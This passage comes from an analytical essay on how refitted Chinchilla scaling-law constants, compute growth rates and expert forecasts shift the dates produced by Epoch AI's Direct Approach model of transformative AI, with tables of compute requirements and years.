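The two curves cross at about 2.14 nats per token, near the largest runs in the data. Below that, the refit needs more compute, because its curve is already flattening. A loss of 1.90 takes 15 times as much compute as in the original fit, and a loss of 1.80 is below the refit's floor, so no amount would be enough. With the five odd runs included, the floor is 1.89, and even 1.90 would take around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. (That figure is very rough, since rounding the floor to two decimals could change the remaining gap of 0.01 by half.)

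The right kind of target depends on what the forecaster knows. The Direct Approach needs a gap between the model's loss and E, because a judge's evidence builds up at the rate of the divergence between model and text. A fixed total loss makes sense if the forecaster has seen models gain a certain ability at a certain measured loss and wants to know when they will reach a somewhat lower one, since measured losses don't depend on the estimate of E. Two forecasters using different kinds of target could therefore both be right to revise their dates in opposite directions after adopting the refit.

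Floors below 1.69, such as Bryant and Liu's 1.46, also matter. A simple power law in compute with the same floor shows the size of the effect, although their own equation has a different form. If the power law matches the refit's loss and slope at 10²² FLOPs, its reducible loss there is 0.68 nats instead of 0.32, so its exponent must be 0.085 instead of 0.178.

This curve reaches a total loss of 1.90 with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of what the refit requires. But getting within 0.1 of its floor takes about 7 × 10³¹ FLOPs, and getting within 0.0044 takes around 10⁴⁸, which no trend in spending or hardware reaches. Choosing a floor of 1.69 or 1.82 changes Epoch's requirement by less than three orders of magnitude, while a floor of 1.46 would raise it by thirteen or more, effectively leaving no forecast date.

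### The refit in Epoch's notebook

Epoch published a Python notebook with the original 2023 paper and later an interactive model on its website. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes what happened when its researchers put the refitted constants into a copy of the notebook. (The interactive model didn't let users edit the scaling law.)

| Notebook output | Original constants | Refit |
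|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement, to the nearest power of ten | 10³⁶ FLOPs | 10³⁴ FLOPs |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

The calculation above predicts this direction for a fixed gap. The size also agrees, since a fall of 2.6 orders of magnitude could easily appear as two after rounding.

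Convergence Analysis also ran the forecast with constants from the fit that included the five odd runs, and got much earlier dates. Those dates are unreliable because the standard error of the constant B in that fit is about five times B itself. If the notebook draws B from a normal distribution that wide, about 42% of the draws are negative, though B cannot be negative.

The forecast with the original constants has a related problem, because its simulation probably spreads the dates too widely. Epoch AI describes drawing A, B and the two exponents from separate normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. At Epoch's median gap, shifting the data exponent alone up or down by that much moves the requirement between about 10³² and 10³⁹ FLOPs. In real fits, B and the data exponent rise together, and their effects partly cancel, but separate draws leave out this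 correlation. The refit raised both, and its requirement would be about 85 times lower with the old B.

### Why the notebook and the interactive model start from different dates

With the original constants, the notebook's median is 2054, while Convergence Analysis got 2033 from the interactive model. Convergence Analysis suspected that the notebook and the interactive model used different estimates of the slowdown factor and the required k-performance and generated the compute requirements differently.

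Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates seem to be the same as the interactive model's. Their 15th and 85th percentiles for k-performance, 3,129 and 141,714 tokens, correspond to the same lognormal distribution as the interactive model's 80% interval, and the slowdown figures also match.

The requirements were generated differently. In July 2023, Epoch AI added its downward adjustment for an upper bound, which alone would lower the notebook's 10³⁶ to about 10³³. In October 2023, it also raised its defaults for growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. The interactive model's page also lists A as 306 instead of 406, which would lower the requirement by a factor of 2.3 if the program used that value. This explanation is based on the published descriptions, not a comparison of the code, but the July adjustment is large enough to account for much of the gap.

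After the adjustment, the refit lowers the median requirement by 1.9 orders of magnitude instead of 2.6. At the previous section's rough rate of 0.58 orders of magnitude a year, that reduction would move the interactive model's date by about three years.

### How many years an order of magnitude takes

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year.

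Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. At the high end, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

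The higher rates are a poor match for a loss target because they measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. The Epoch newsletter attributes much of that fall to better training data. Carefully chosen or AI-written data can improve a model's test scores without making it better at predicting ordinary human text, which is what the target loss measures. Tadepalli's main estimate is also for the compute needed to run a model, not train it. For a loss target, 3x a year is a reasonable central value. Combined with 5x annual growth in compute, it makes effective compute grow 15x a year.

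That pace may not last. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Training time has grown 1.4x a year, so if runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6x a year unless developers added chips faster.

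The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of them, their growth will depend on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers. The benefit of that change grew with scale, from a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that helps more as training runs grow. The experiments were small, with the largest using about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the effect at today's scales is uncertain.

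The table converts the disagreements between fits into years at three annual growth rates. The 5x column combines 2.5x growth in compute with a 2x improvement in algorithms. The 2.2x column assumes that training budgets stop growing, so compute rises only with chip performance per dollar, at 1.49x a year. It also assumes that algorithms improve 1.5x a year.

| Disagreement | Factor in compute | Years at 15x | Years at 5x | Years at 2.2x |
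|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit and refit, gap of 0.1 | 24 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Original fit and refit, gap of 0.01 | 190 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Original fit and refit, gap of 0.0044 | 400 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Original fit and refit, gap of 0.001 | 1,500 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Original fit and refit, total loss of 1.90 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Near-equal fits, smallest range | 14 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
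| Near-equal fits, largest range | 146 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

At today's pace of compute growth, even a 400-fold difference in the compute required moves the forecast date by only about two years. The notebook's shift is ten years for two orders of magnitude because compute is growing more slowly by then, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. By the 2040s, most of the simulated futures have reached limits on spending. In the interactive model, the median limit is 0.14% of gross world product, or about $165 billion at the 2023 level, and after that the budget can grow only as fast as the world economy.

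Grok 4, released in mid-2025, is the largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If all of that compute went into predicting text, it is already more than a gap of 0.1 requires in either fit. If effective compute grew 15x a year from there, it would reach Epoch's median requirement, before the downward adjustment, in about 2030 with the refit and 2032 with the original constants.

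The later date is hard to believe, though, because training costs have been rising 3.5x a year, and seven more years at that rate would raise the cost of a $100 million run to over $600 billion. If growth instead dropped to 2.2x a year at the start of 2030, the refit's date would slip only to 2031, while the original fit's would slip to late 2038. The two dates would then be more than seven years apart, because the last few orders of magnitude would take so long.

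Growth could also speed up. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems that do AI research make software progress accelerate without extra compute in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. If that happened, a factor of 400 might take only months.

### The range from near-equal fits

The last two rows of the table use the range that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among curves that fit the same runs equally well. Based on that range, a forecaster who picks one of these curves could be off by one to two years at current growth rates, or by three to six years if budgets stop growing.

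These figures understate the problem for a forecast like Epoch's. Mlodozeniec and Frei's extrapolations reach only about 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which developers have already passed. Epoch's target is ten or more orders of magnitude beyond the Chinchilla runs, and curves with different exponents diverge further over that distance. The range also applies to a given total loss. If that loss is below some of the fitted floors, the range has no upper end, because those fits never reach it at any scale.

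### Compared with the forecast's other inputs

The target gap is proportional to the slowdown factor divided by the required k-performance, so both affect the date through the same steep power law. A tenfold change in either changes the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude with the original fit and 5.6 with the refit.

Convergence Analysis varied both inputs in the interactive model, and Hadshar replaced the model's growth rates with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament's participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The last column below comes from the original scaling law, before Epoch's downward adjustment.

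| Change | Median date | Change in compute requirement, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Refit, in the notebook | 2054 to 2044 | −2.6 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2033 to 2039 | +2.5 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 2033 to 2076 | +8.0 |
| Ten times the k-performance | 2033 to 2057 | +6.5 |
| XPT experts' growth rates | 2036 to 2052 | None |
| XPT superforecasters' growth rates | 2036 to 2065 | None |

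The starting dates differ because the tests used different versions of the model, so only the shifts are comparable. Replacing the original fit with the refit changes the compute requirement about as much as a modest change in the assumed skill of human judges, but in the opposite direction. Epoch's 80% interval for that skill spans a factor of 66. The length of text is equally debatable, since one could reasonably require a model's writing to pass as human over ten papers instead of one.

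Lowering the requirement also moves the interactive model's date less than raising it does, because the model rules out requirements that past training runs have already met. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025.

The XPT inputs instead move the date by slowing the growth in compute. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch's estimate at the time of 34% to 91%. Hadshar found that this difference affected the date most, closely followed by the forecasters' lower estimates of algorithmic progress. Training costs have since grown by about 250% a year, far above all three ranges. This is strong evidence against the 2052 and 2065 dates as forecasts from current trends.

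Those dates come from the model, and the participants' own forecasts were much lower. The model gives a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. When asked directly for the probability of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than spending and algorithms, such as the compute requirement itself or the assumption that a model with enough compute would transform the economy.
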